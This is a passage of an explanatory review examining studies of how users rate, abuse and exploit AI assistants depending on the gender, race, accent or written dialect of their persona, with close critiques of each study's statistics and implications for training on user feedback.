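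A warmer persona could still get higher overall ratings even if people don't consider it more helpful. Jung and Bozzon cite research in which users were more willing to cooperate with and adopt a chatbot introduced through a warm metaphor. Metaphors that suggested high competence had the opposite effect, perhaps because the chatbot failed to meet users' expectations. If that also applied to gender, a persona that users expect to be very competent might lose its initial advantage once they had tried it.

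A gap that looks small on a rating scale can matter in user feedback. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve, users press thumbs up whenever it passes a fixed level, and 65% of replies in one voice get a thumbs up. A second voice with an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, like the gap between Goodman's two younger voices, would get about 70%. With an advantage of 0.03 standard deviations, about the average gender gap in that study, it would get only about 66%. Both gaps come from trust scores rather than satisfaction ratings, so the example can only indicate the rough size of the effect.

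### How the average gaps compare

The table sets out the main comparisons. "Ahead" means significantly higher on the measure named.

| Study | Cue and participants | Measure | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | Computer voice; 40 people | Informativeness, friendliness | Tutor: male ahead on computers, female on relationships. Evaluator: male ahead on friendliness |
| Jones and Zellou | Synthetic voice; 85 students | Competence, knowledge, helpfulness, likability | No significant gender gap |
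| Goodman | Synthetic voice; 150 younger and older adults | Trust | Younger man ahead of younger woman by 0.10 points out of 5; gap of 0.02 averaged over both ages |
| Helme-Guizon and colleagues, screenshot | Name and avatar; 297 people | Warmth, competence, attitude, intended use | No significant gap |
| Helme-Guizon and colleagues, live chat | Male or female chatbot; 474 people | Warmth, competence, attitude, intended use | No significant gap |
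| Roozen and colleagues | Financial chatbot; 420 people | Competence, willingness to consult | Male ahead |
| Pfeuffer and colleagues | Conversational agent in mathematics and finance | Competence | Female ahead |
| *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender* | Voice on follow-up calls; women who had given birth | Warmth, competence | Female ahead on both |
| *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* | Robot; 89 people | Competence, trust in ability | No gender effect |
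| *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* | Robot; about 130 people, judging by the reported statistics | Trust | Female ahead by 0.80 points out of 9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 robots; over 1,100 survey responses | General preference | Female preferred |

Counting the rows in favor of each gender would be a poor way to estimate the average gap, because the studies use different scales and tasks, and some null results may be missing. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, could deal with some of these problems. The closest one is *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025), but it covers the social cues of text chatbots in general, so its overall estimate doesn't measure the gap between female and male assistants.

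Most of the results also reflect first impressions. Participants in one of Helme-Guizon and colleagues' experiments judged a screenshot, and the students in Jones and Zellou's study heard each voice give ten facts. Someone who has used an assistant for months knows how often it is right, and may pay less attention to its voice. Fadaei and colleagues' experiment used 2026 language models, but it can't isolate the effect of gender on ratings because it also varied the chatbots' manner.

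## When the same act is rated differently depending on the assistant's gender

The average rating gaps between female and male assistants are mostly small or inconsistent, but differences in how users rate particular acts can cancel out in an average. Users might prefer apologies in a woman's voice and firm refusals in a man's, and still rate the two voices equally overall. This would be a persona-by-conduct interaction, in which the same act is rated higher or lower depending on the persona.

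Suppose the airline's assistant books the wrong flight, corrects the mistake, and then either apologizes or offers a $10 credit. The airline tries both responses in both voices and gets these average ratings out of five (the numbers are invented):

| | Apologizes | Offers a credit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's voice | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Man's voice | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

On average, the woman's voice is rated 0.3 points higher than the man's, but the two are rated equally when they offer the credit. Apologizing instead raises the rating of the woman's voice by 0.2 points and lowers that of the man's by 0.4. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6 points.

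If the man's voice had instead scored 3.9 for the apology and 3.7 for the credit, it would still average 3.8, 0.3 points behind the woman's. But there would be no interaction, because both voices would score 0.2 points higher for the apology than for the credit. The airline would then conclude that customers prefer an apology from either voice. From the ratings in the table, it would conclude that customers want an apology from a woman and a credit from a man, and training on such ratings could teach the two voices to behave differently.

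Interactions are harder to detect than average gaps because they compare two differences, each with its own random error. If each person rates only one of the four combinations, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average gap, so a study needs four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 3,100 people instead of 780. Four of the experiments below had fewer than 600 participants.

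### Errors and apologies

For *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang had 21 women and 19 men order items from shopping lists through a mock smart speaker. An experimenter behind a partition secretly controlled its replies. Each participant used six assistants, one for each pairing of a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice with one of two responses to an error. The assistant confused two words that sound the same, such as "flour" and "flower", and got the item right on the second try. It then either apologized and explained the confusion, or gave the participant a $10 credit.

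Participants rated the assistants as warmer when they apologized (3.98 against 3.80 out of 5), but were more satisfied with the error handling when the assistants compensated them with the credit (4.47 against 4.22). They also rated the feminine voice as slightly more competent than the masculine one. Mahmood and Huang had predicted that a feminine voice would do better with an apology and a masculine voice with compensation, but the ratings showed no such pattern. The interaction between voice and response was not significant for satisfaction (p = .83), warmth (p = .66) or competence (p = .79).

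The paper nevertheless reports that men preferred apologetic feminine assistants to apologetic masculine ones. The evidence comes from videos of the sessions, in which two coders counted visible reactions such as smiles, laughs, nods and frowns. Men reacted 1.47 times on average to the apologetic feminine assistant and 0.61 times to the apologetic masculine one. A frown counted as much as a smile, so the count measures how expressive the men were rather than which assistant they preferred. One man's laughs alone could account for 0.26 of the 0.86 difference, since he laughed six times with the apologetic feminine assistant and once with the masculine one.

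For each of six ratings and behaviors, Mahmood and Huang tested whether voice and response interacted, and whether that interaction differed between men and women. Two of these twelve tests were significant. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, two or more would be significant about 12% of the time. The other significant result was that participants and the ambiguous assistant talked over each other less when it apologized than when it offered the credit. But participants in the main experiment rated that voice 3.93 on a scale where 5 was masculine, so we can learn little from this result about voices that people hear as neutral.

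In the study, men interrupted the assistant during its error in 19.8% of trials and women in 9.6%, and the assistant's voice made no significant difference (p = .44). The paper doesn't report a separate test of whether men interrupted the feminine voice more during errors, but it did test this for the rest of the conversation and found no such pattern (p = .46). Some popular accounts misreport these results. *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?*, for example, says that men are more likely to interrupt an assistant when it has a female persona.

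Rese and Witthohn (2025), in *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure*, studied a larger group and a more serious kind of error. They asked 300 people in Germany to read a chat in which a customer wanted a new mobile phone contract. The chatbot appeared as a woman called Klara, a man called Klaas or a gender-neutral character called Klaro. In every version it first offered the wrong contract and then misunderstood the customer. It eventually found the right contract in half of the versions but not in the others.

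Satisfaction depended far more on whether the chatbot solved the problem than on its persona, averaging 5.22 out of 7 when it did and 1.81 when it didn't. Participants rated Klara as warmer than Klaas overall (4.53 versus 4.09), but rated neither as significantly more competent.

Rese and Witthohn also suggest that failure lowers warmth ratings more for a male chatbot than for a female one. Users rated Klaas 0.65 points lower on warmth when the chatbot failed than when it recovered, which was a significant drop. Klara's rating dropped by 0.35 points, which was not significant. But one drop being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ in size. They differ by only 0.30 points, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.33 for that difference. The direct test of the interaction across all three chatbots was not significant either (p = .29). The experiment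 supports the claim that users rate the female chatbot as warmer in general, but not that they forgive its failures more readily.

### Refusing sexual harassment

When a user makes a sexual remark, an assistant might refuse politely or flirt back. Leisten and Rieser (2022), in *Voice Assistants' Response Strategies to Sexual Harassment and Their Relation to Gender*, tested whether people judge these replies differently in male and female voices. Seventy-seven online raters, mostly from the UK and the US, listened to eight replies to prompts such as "Do you want to kiss me?" Four of the replies were polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", and four were flirtatious, such as "In the cloud no one knows what you're wearing". Two male and two female synthetic voices spoke the replies. The raters scored how appropriate each reply was compared with a reference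 reply worth 100 points, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

In earlier research, people who read replies to harassment as text found polite refusals much more appropriate than flirtation. Leisten and Rieser report the same pattern for male voices but no clear difference for female ones. They suggest that people hold conflicting expectations of how women should respond to harassment, so neither reply seems right from a female assistant. If so, refusing politely would improve a female assistant's ratings less than a male one's.

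The evidence for this is fragile. The interaction was only just significant (p = .045). The researchers did no power analysis and acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. Participants' ratings were also not very consistent across the four refusals or across the four flirtatious replies. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of such consistency, was .56 for the refusals and .51 for the flirtation, below the usual minimum of .70. The two types of reply were also unevenly split between the genders. The reported correlation of .25 between reply type and voice gender means that about five in eight of the replies in one gender's voices were refusals, compared with three in eight in the other's. An unusually good or bad reply could therefore have affected one gender's ratings more than the other's.

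The paper's numbers also don't match its conclusion. Its statistical model codes female voices and polite refusals as +1, and male voices and flirtation as −1. The coefficient is −0.011 for the type of reply and −0.018 for the interaction. The difference between refusal and flirtation should then be 2 × (−0.011 + 0.018) = 0.014 for male voices and 2 × (−0.011 − 0.018) = −0.058 for female voices. This implies that people distinguished between the replies mainly when the voice was female, and that they slightly preferred flirtation from those voices.

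The numbers fit the paper's conclusion only if the paper describes the coding of both variables backwards. That may well be what happened, but the effect would still be small. Refusals in male voices would score 0.058 points higher than flirtation, about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation. The paper suggests a much larger difference when it describes people as finding one reply highly appropriate and the other not.

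The participants were also bystanders who listened to recordings. With a deployed assistant, the user who made the sexual remark rates the refusal, and may react to it quite differently.

### Managers who grant or withhold a reward

Assistants increasingly make decisions that affect people, and users may resent an unwelcome decision more from one persona than from another. Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, tested this with 556 US adults. Participants worked in teams of three to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects. They were told that a manager would give the best player an extra £0.50. The manager was described as human or AI, and as female, male or of unspecified gender. To explain the AI's gender, the instructions said that its training data came only from groups of people of that gender. In reality there was no manager,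 and the winner was chosen at random.

Afterwards, participants rated the manager from 0 to 10 on trustworthiness, competence, fairness and whether they would work with a similar manager again. Participants who won the award gave higher ratings. The table shows participants' fairness ratings of the AI managers, in points above or below the ratings from people who received the award from a human man. The figures adjust for participants' earlier opinions, their background and how much they thought they had contributed.

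| AI manager | Women who won | Women who did not win | Men who won | Men who did not win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −1.1 | −3.5 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| Male | +0.6 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Unspecified gender | −0.4 | −3.6 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

Participants who did not receive the award rated the female AI manager less fair than the male one, by about 2.1 points among women and about 1.5 points among men. Cui and Yasseri conclude that people penalize female AI managers more than male ones for an unfavorable decision.

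But this conclusion requires an interaction, meaning that missing the award must lower ratings more under the female AI manager than under the male one, and the paper mainly compares each group with the people who won under a human man. Women rated the female AI lower than the male AI even when they won. Missing the award lowered women's fairness ratings by 2.3 points for the female AI and 1.9 points for the male AI, so most of the gap among women who lost was also present among women who won. Among men the pattern looks more like an interaction, with a drop of 2.7 points for the female AI and only 0.7 for the male AI.

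On all four ratings, the drop was larger for the female AI manager than for the male one, by 0.4 to 1.4 points among women and 1.5 to 2.0 among men. But based on the standard errors in the paper, each of these differences has a standard error of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 points, so none is clearly distinguishable from chance. Women who missed the award also rated the AI of unspecified gender as low as the female one, though they should have rated it higher if they were penalizing the manager for being female.

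Cui and Yasseri then worked with Ruiqing Han on two larger, preregistered experiments with the same game, described in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*. All the managers were AIs. In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description that presented their manager as either highly capable or rather hesitant. The only sign of the manager's gender was the pronoun "she" or "he", and some descriptions used neither.

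The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, nor did it interact with whether people received the award. About 780 people missed the award, enough to detect a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the female and male managers. The fairness gaps in the earlier experiment were more than twice that size. After an unfavorable decision, describing the manager as capable raised all six ratings regardless of gender. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because a pronoun is a weaker cue than a label and a story about gendered training data, but the penalty for female AI managers did not appear in the larger study.

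In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw the manager's face instead of a description. They often disagreed about whether a face looked male or female, so Han and colleagues grouped the managers by how feminine or masculine each participant considered the face. Managers with feminine-looking faces were rated higher for trust and competence than those with masculine-looking faces, although the researchers had predicted harsher judgments of female managers.

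The advantage was significant among people who won the award but not among those who missed it, but the direct test again found no significant interaction between gender and the award. Participants were also grouped by how feminine they found the face rather than by random assignment, and someone who liked a face for another reason might have seen it as more feminine. The experiment gives some evidence of a rating gap when an AI has a face, but no good evidence that the gap depends on the manager's decision.

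### Whether the task fits the persona

None of these experiments firmly establishes that users rate an apology, a refusal or an unwelcome decision differently depending on the assistant's gender. There is more evidence that the effect of gender on ratings depends on the task, as Nass and colleagues found with their tutors.

In DeAndrea (2026), *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, participants evaluated assistants that appeared female or male and performed either a stereotypically feminine or a stereotypically masculine task. Participants showed no overall preference for either gender. Assistants that participants perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones, while the credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task. If this holds more generally, a company would see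 little difference between its personas' average ratings, but its feminine persona would get lower ratings on stereotypically masculine tasks.

Several independent studies have found an interaction between the assistant's gender and its task, which isn't true of any of the interactions between gender and conduct. But results on finance and tutoring conflict, so the task interaction isn't reliable enough to predict how users will rate the assistant in a particular product.

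The largest relevant experiment found little effect of gender. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University, in which AI callers with male- or female-sounding voices discussed politics with about 4,300 US adults. Half the participants discussed national defense, which people stereotype as a masculine issue, and the other half discussed aid to the poor, which people stereotype as feminine.

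Arguing a case is assertive, and Dolan describes one theory that listeners see a speaker as less authoritative when the speaker's gender clashes with their expectations. In these calls, however, the voice made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their minds. With about 2,150 people per voice, the study was large enough to detect an average difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But it measured persuasion rather than approval, and people can be persuaded by a caller they dislike.

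## Do users rate assistants differently by race, accent or dialect?

Users may assign an assistant a race or ethnicity based on its picture, accent or written dialect. Each cue changes a different part of what the user rates, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. The airline could show a Black agent's portrait next to its refund answer without changing a word. It could have an Indian-accented voice read the answer aloud, which would change how the words sound and perhaps how easy they are to follow. If it rewrote the answer in African American English, customers would be rating different words. The portrait is therefore the cleanest test of whether race affects ratings, and the written dialect is the least clean.

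### Pictures and labels

Davis, Olsen and colleagues (2023), in *I'm Only Human?*, asked participants to book a trip to New York City and negotiate the price with a sales bot. The bot worked the same way for everyone, but its cartoon avatar was colored to look Black, Asian or white. Participants rated the Black bot as the most competent and the most human, and they were more satisfied with it. They also found it the warmest, according to GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023).

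The researchers had predicted the opposite, because Americans tend to stereotype Black people as less competent and less warm than white or Asian people. They explained the result by expectation violation, in which someone who clearly breaks a stereotype can be judged more extremely in the opposite direction. Vanessa Perry, one of the researchers, told GW Today that Black men still rarely negotiate on behalf of corporations, so seeing one in that role may have reversed the stereotype. The bot also represented the owner of a short-term rental, and participants who thought Black people were less likely to own property may have found a Black owner especially impressive.

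This is plausible, but every participant met the bot in the same role, so the experiment could not test whether surprise caused the high ratings. If it did, the advantage should shrink once users have dealt with many Black-presenting bots and disappear in jobs where people expect to meet Black staff. Alternatively, participants may have rated the Black-presenting bot generously to avoid seeming prejudiced.

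A later and much larger experiment found no general advantage for either a Black or a white AI. Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, recruited 1,008 people in the US. About a third were Black, a third were white, and the rest identified as Asian, mixed or other. Each person played 15 rounds of a game with an AI teammate, trying to trap a pig on a small grid. Players gained 25 points for catching the pig or 5 for leaving through an exit, and lost one for every move.

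As in Cui and Yasseri's study of AI managers, the researchers signaled race mainly through what they said about the AI's training data. They told some participants that the AI had learned by observing Black people and others that it had learned by observing white people. Some participants in each group also saw a photo of a Black or white person. A control group heard nothing about race. In reality, every AI teammate used the same simple path-finding program.

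Dulam and Dancy analyzed the scores of 935 participants. The AI's supposed background had no significant overall effect (p = .12), but its effect differed between the three participant groups (p < .01). Participants in the Asian, mixed and other group scored better when the AI was labeled white than when it was labeled Black, and they described the white-labeled AI more favorably. Black participants tended to rate the AI as intelligent regardless of their own scores.

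The paper reports that white participants found the Black-labeled AI slightly more cooperative than the white-labeled one, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that every group was most positive about the white-labeled one. The interaction is also small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores by the reported statistics. It covers all seven versions of the story and photo, including the control, so it doesn't establish that the contrast between Black and white labels mattered. And a game score measures how well two players coordinated, which is only loosely related to how a user would rate an assistant.

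If the effect of a racial label depends on the user's group, the same persona could get higher ratings than others on one app and lower ratings on another app with different users.

Some users may not associate an assistant's picture with a race. For *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Americans who used AI companions, and most had never given their companion a race. One said of the avatars on the companion app Replika, "I just assume it's just a random avatar."

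A racial label can also change what a language model does. Wang and colleagues told three models to play characters of a stated race and gave them personality questionnaires. All three gave more submissive answers as an Asian character than as a white one. Users' ratings of companions with such labels would therefore reflect both the label and the change in behavior. Davis and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same bot throughout.

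### Voices and accents

In April 2021, while Apple was testing two new American voices for Siri, some people on Twitter said the new voices sounded Black. Holliday (2023) tested this with 485 US listeners in *Siri, you've changed! Acoustic properties and racialized judgments of voice assistants*. Each listener heard all four American Siri voices read the same passage, guessed each speaker's race, age and region, and rated four personal traits on seven-point scales.

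| Siri voice | Heard as Black | Heard as white | Traits that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 (older, male) | 3% | 73% | Less friendly |
| Voice 2 (new, implied female) | 37% | 48% | None |
| Voice 3 (new, implied male) | 42% | 43% | Less competent, less professional, funnier |
| Voice 4 (older, female) | 1% | 78% | None |

The ratings of Voice 3 match a pattern Holliday notes, in which American listeners tend to rate Black human speakers lower on traits related to competence but often higher on sociability. Yet more than a third of listeners also heard Voice 2 as Black, and its competence ratings were not unusual. If sounding Black lowers competence ratings, it should have done so for both voices, unless the effect applies mainly to men.

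Listeners also thought Voice 3 was younger and more Southern than the others. About 37% put its age at 18 to 25, and 32% placed it in the Southeast, compared with under 8% for every other voice. Either impression could lower ratings for competence and professionalism. A more direct test would compare listeners who heard Voice 3 as Black with those who heard it as white. If only the first group rated it less competent, differences in sound quality could not be the reason, because both groups heard the same recording.

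Holliday also found that voices with lower pitch and a breathier quality tended to be heard as Black, though with only four voices this finding is preliminary. Neither feature alone explains the judgments. Voice 3 was about as low as Voice 1, which few people heard as Black, and Voice 2 was about as breathy as Voice 4.

She found no significant differences between listeners of different races. But only 7% of the listeners, about 34 people, were Black, so she could have missed a sizable difference.

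Experiments on other accents have had different results. In Jones and Zellou's study, students rated American-accented tutors as more competent and helpful than Spanish-accented ones. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) found no significant differences in ratings between accents, although teachers seemed to treat the agents differently.

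The 33 teachers worked in groups of three with a voice agent called Phoenix, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini and spoke with a British, Indian or African American accent. The model had no information about its accent. Each group discussed favorite fruits, ranked items for surviving a shipwreck, and thought of more items to bring. Afterwards, the teachers rated Phoenix's proficiency, manners and personality, and drew what they imagined it looked like.

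The survey was too small to settle much. The 31 teachers who completed it were split across four conditions, and only six heard the African American accent, because a technical fault left two of the four groups with that accent with text and no sound. Accent accounted for 13% of the variation in the teachers' ratings of Phoenix's manners. That would be a medium-sized effect if real, but chance could easily produce it (p = .27).

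The drawings differed much more. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British accent drew a machine, while 12 of the 17 who heard the Indian or African American accent drew a person. Ravi and colleagues suggest that films and products have taught people to associate British voices with machines. In the videos they analyzed closely, one group used the British-accented Phoenix as a background tool and took its mistakes lightly. Another group asked the Indian-accented Phoenix for its opinion, as they would a colleague. A third group treated the African American-accented Phoenix first as a bot and later as an authority. They laughed at it and called it an "idiot" when it kept getting their ranking wrong.

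These descriptions come from one group per accent, and Phoenix made different mistakes in each. The teachers also influenced each other's impressions within groups, and a different researcher moderated each accent. Although the team had adjusted the pitch of the voices to make them sound gender-neutral, ten of the 11 teachers in the Indian-accented groups described Phoenix as male, and six of the ten in the British-accented groups described it as female. The study offers good reasons to look beyond survey ratings, but it can't establish that people forgive errors less readily in an African American voice.

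Software also produces some accents better than others. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel and colleagues asked 250 people to rate commercial synthetic voices meant to share their own accent, and found that quality differed between American, British, Australian, Indian and African accents. An assistant's Nigerian voice could therefore get lower ratings than its American one because the software imitates Nigerian speech badly, even if users have nothing against the accent.

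### Written dialect

African American English has its own grammar. "She be working late", for example, means that she regularly works late, and a second negative strengthens the first instead of canceling it. Chatbots can write this way, and several teams expected speakers of the dialect to want them to.

In the largest experiment, *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a watch. For each question, an agent suggested an answer, which participants could accept or ignore and work out their own. One agent wrote in standard English and the other in the participant's dialect or slang. GPT-4 wrote the suggestions beforehand, and other people checked that they sounded like the intended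 variety.

The table shows the advantage of the standard-English agent in standard deviations. A negative number means that the other agent did better.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (share of suggestions accepted) | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
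| Lower frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Choice between the two agents | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Speakers of African American English favored the standard-English agent on every measure except social presence, the sense that someone is there. Basoah and colleagues had predicted that, on every measure, participants would favor the agent that wrote like them. Roughly 61% to 70% of the African American English speakers chose the standard-English agent, depending on how the researchers calculated their figure of 0.44. Queer slang speakers were evenly split. They found the slang agent more frustrating but also felt more social presence with it.

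The differences in trust and satisfaction are small but would matter in user feedback. If 65% of standard-English replies got a thumbs up, a satisfaction gap of 0.20 would mean that about 57% of replies in African American English got one, under the same bell-curve assumption as for Goodman's voices.

These figures cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized that the agent was using their dialect or slang. Some of the others may have missed it because the imitation was poor, and leaving them out could make the dialect agents look better than they were.

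In *Finding A Voice*, Finch and colleagues tested written dialect and an African American voice separately. They took 100 ready-made conversations with chatbots in roles such as teacher or doctor, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines with a low, medium or high amount of African American English. Twelve students who regularly used the dialect rated the written versions. They rated the standard-English version highest on every conversational quality, with the largest leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role, and rated the versions with the most dialect lowest.

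Eight students then rated spoken versions. They gave the highest ratings to an African American voice reading the standard-English text, preferring it to a standard American voice reading the same words. The African American voice still rated higher than the standard voice with a little dialect added, both for warmth and for how much the students wanted to talk to it. With a lot of dialect, most of its ratings fell below those of the standard voice.

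Eight people from one university are too few for a firm conclusion, and they judged other people's conversations rather than their own. Finch and colleagues also used one speaker for each accent. They cloned the African American voice from an interview and the standard one from audiobook recordings, so the African American voice may simply have sounded more conversational. The experiment is still useful because the students reacted differently to two cues that other researchers might both have labeled "Black".

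### Prejudice against the dialect or objection to the imitation

People who speak African American English prefer a chatbot that doesn't, possibly because they have absorbed a prejudice against the dialect. Schools and employers have long treated it as bad English, and its speakers may judge a chatbot by the same standard, as some of Basoah and colleagues' participants did. One wrote that the standard-English agent sounded intelligent, while the other agent seemed not to know "how to speak proper English".

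Another explanation is that they objected to a machine imitating them. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others thought the agent was stereotyping or mocking Black culture. Meta faced a similar objection over Liv, an AI profile introduced in 2023 as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Liv talked about fried chicken and collard greens, and critics called it a caricature. Meta shut down Liv and its other AI profiles after they went viral in 2025.

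The comments don't clearly favor either explanation. The researchers labeled 2.6% of comments from African American English speakers "unserious" and 1.6% "improper", which fits prejudice against the dialect. They labeled 3.4% "unnatural" and 1.4% "disrespectful", which fits an objection to the imitation. Many more participants said the standard-English agent was easy to understand (15.6%) or suitably formal (11.6%).

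The remarks about formality suggest a third explanation. People may like their dialect but think it belongs among friends and family, and expect a tool that answers factual questions to write formally. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports evidence for this from other varieties of English. Native speakers compared pairs of assistant replies, one in the dialect as a user might write it and one in a version meant for an assistant. They preferred the assistant version in 53% of pairs for Indian English, 74% for Scottish, 80% for Australian and around 90% or more for Philippine, Nigerian and Irish English. In their comments, they described the user version as too colloquial or informal for an assistant.

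Students who tested Finch and colleagues' spoken chatbots preferred the cloned African American voice, which suggests that they didn't object to every assistant that seemed Black or every machine that imitated a Black speaker. They seem to have objected to the wording, especially when it was exaggerated. The versions with the most dialect had far more altered spellings to show pronunciation, and some students noted that the chatbots sounded like young men, although the models were supposed to write as a middle-aged woman.

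Wang and colleagues found that users can also dislike an assistant's performance of race even when it uses no dialect. Their 12 interviewees chose a race and gender for a companion and chatted with two versions of it. One had instructions to bring up its race, and wrote lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." The other had instructions not to claim any race. Most interviewees preferred the second version, and some thought it was better at playing the race they had chosen. Annoyance at a forced performance can explain this preference, whereas prejudice against a dialect can't, since the first version didn't use one.

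Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by asking people who speak the dialect to write the chatbot's replies. If the problem is bad imitation, these replies should get much better ratings than GPT-4's. If it is prejudice, they should still get worse ratings than replies in standard English. If it is formality, they should get low ratings when the chatbot answers tax questions and high ratings when it acts as a companion. The models in both dialect experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write the dialect more convincingly.

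Training on low ratings for replies in a dialect can teach an assistant users' bias along with their accurate feedback, because both produce the same low rating. A company should learn from users who mark down a clumsy imitation, but it would probably not want its assistant to learn from users who mark down the same facts because they think the grammar is inferior.

### Why the direction of the gap changes

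These studies disagree partly because they used different racial cues. A Black avatar raised ratings, written African American English lowered them, and African American voices raised them in some cases and lowered them in others. A company that finds a gap with one cue cannot assume that another cue will produce a gap of the same size or direction.

Users' expectations probably matter too, but surprise could explain both good and bad results. A Black negotiator might do well because users didn't expect one, and a chatbot that uses dialect might do badly for the same reason. Expectation violation is a useful explanation only if researchers can predict which surprises people will welcome. Users plausibly reward an assistant that seems more capable than they expected and penalize one that seems less suited to its job, but none of these experiments tested that.

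The raters also differed. Holliday's listeners, 70% of them white, rated one voice that often sounded Black as less competent, while Finch and colleagues' students, who all spoke African American English, preferred an African American voice. People may prefer voices from their own group, although Holliday found no difference by listeners' race, and Dulam and Dancy's Black participants did not clearly favor the Black-labeled AI. The two voices also came from different speakers and software, which could explain the contrast even if race had no effect.

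Most of the research compares Black and white personas. Davis and colleagues included an Asian avatar, and Ravi and colleagues an Indian accent. None of the experiments compared users' ratings of a Latino, Indigenous or Arab assistant with their ratings of others that behave the same way. Holliday's listeners rarely used any category except Black and white. Dulam and Dancy combined Asian, mixed-race and other participants into one group, although there is no reason to expect these participants to react alike.

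All of these experiments were also in English, and most took place in the United States, which has its own history of race. Speakers of Hindi, Indonesian, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, who can now choose regional accents in Gemini, have their own ideas about which accents sound educated, rural or foreign. Some other languages have almost no voices to rate. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* mentions a project that had to adapt a Czech voice to speak Lakota, a Native American language. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports that chatbots usually answer in standard English when users write in African American English, Nigerian English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. These users therefore have few chances to get used to an assistant that writes as they do, and their first ratings of one may change as they do.

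## Which personas users abuse and exploit

A customer who dislikes the airline's refund answer can press thumbs down. Some customers will also swear at the assistant, make sexual remarks to it or lie to get their money back. If users do this more often to some personas than to others, the personas' logs will differ even if the assistants behave identically.

Verbal abuse is language that insults, demeans or threatens the assistant. Sexual harassment is harder to define for software, which can't consent or object, so researchers borrow definitions written for people. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) starts from the Linguistic Society of America's definition and counts sexualized comments, insults and demands, but also questions such as "Are you gay?" Under this definition, an assistant with an obvious gender may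 receive more harassment partly because users are curious about it.

Exploitation means taking advantage of an assistant's cooperation for personal gain, such as by inventing a family emergency because the assistant gives refunds for emergencies. It doesn't require rudeness, so a search for insults would miss it.

### How researchers count abuse in logs

The simplest method is to search the logs for offensive words, but a match doesn't show whom the user is swearing at. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, recorded in 2023 on a site where people compare models, for patterns of hostile language. They then had another language model check samples of the matching messages. Of 78 messages that matched the profanity patterns, only nine contained abuse directed at the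 assistant.

Software that detects toxic content has a different weakness because it also flags requests for such content. The conversations came with labels from OpenAI's moderation system, which flags harassment and hate. Of the messages that this system flagged and the word patterns did not, only 8% attacked the assistant. Most of the others asked the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. Both methods flagged only 7% of the messages that either one flagged.

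After correcting for these errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9% of their messages, compared with 3% before the correction. Mistreatment includes insults, threats, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

Human readers can judge context better, though they also disagree. For *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight gender studies students labeled 6,837 user messages on a scale from 1 (not abusive) to −3 (strongly abusive). At least three students read each message. They agreed closely on what was sexual harassment, less on what was sexist, and very little on whether abuse was explicit or implied.

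Abuse rates also depend on whether conversations or messages are counted. Cercas Curry and Rieser found abuse in about 5% of 600,000 conversations, and cite earlier studies with rates of 11% and 30%. These figures can't be compared with percentages of messages, because a single insult can make a long conversation count as abusive.

### Do female personas attract more abuse?

In the classic study, *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) compared the logs of nine chatbots, of which four presented as female, four as male and one as a robot. Using a dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms they had compiled for the study, they found that users directed more sexual attention and swear words at the female bots and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. The bots' gender affected the style of the conversations more than the topics. Brahnam and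 De Angeli also report that giving a bot a gender made users less inhibited in general.

With only four bots of each gender, one unusual bot could have shifted the result, and the bots may also have differed in their scripts and users. If the dictionary contained more insults for women than for men, that alone would have increased the measured abuse of female bots.

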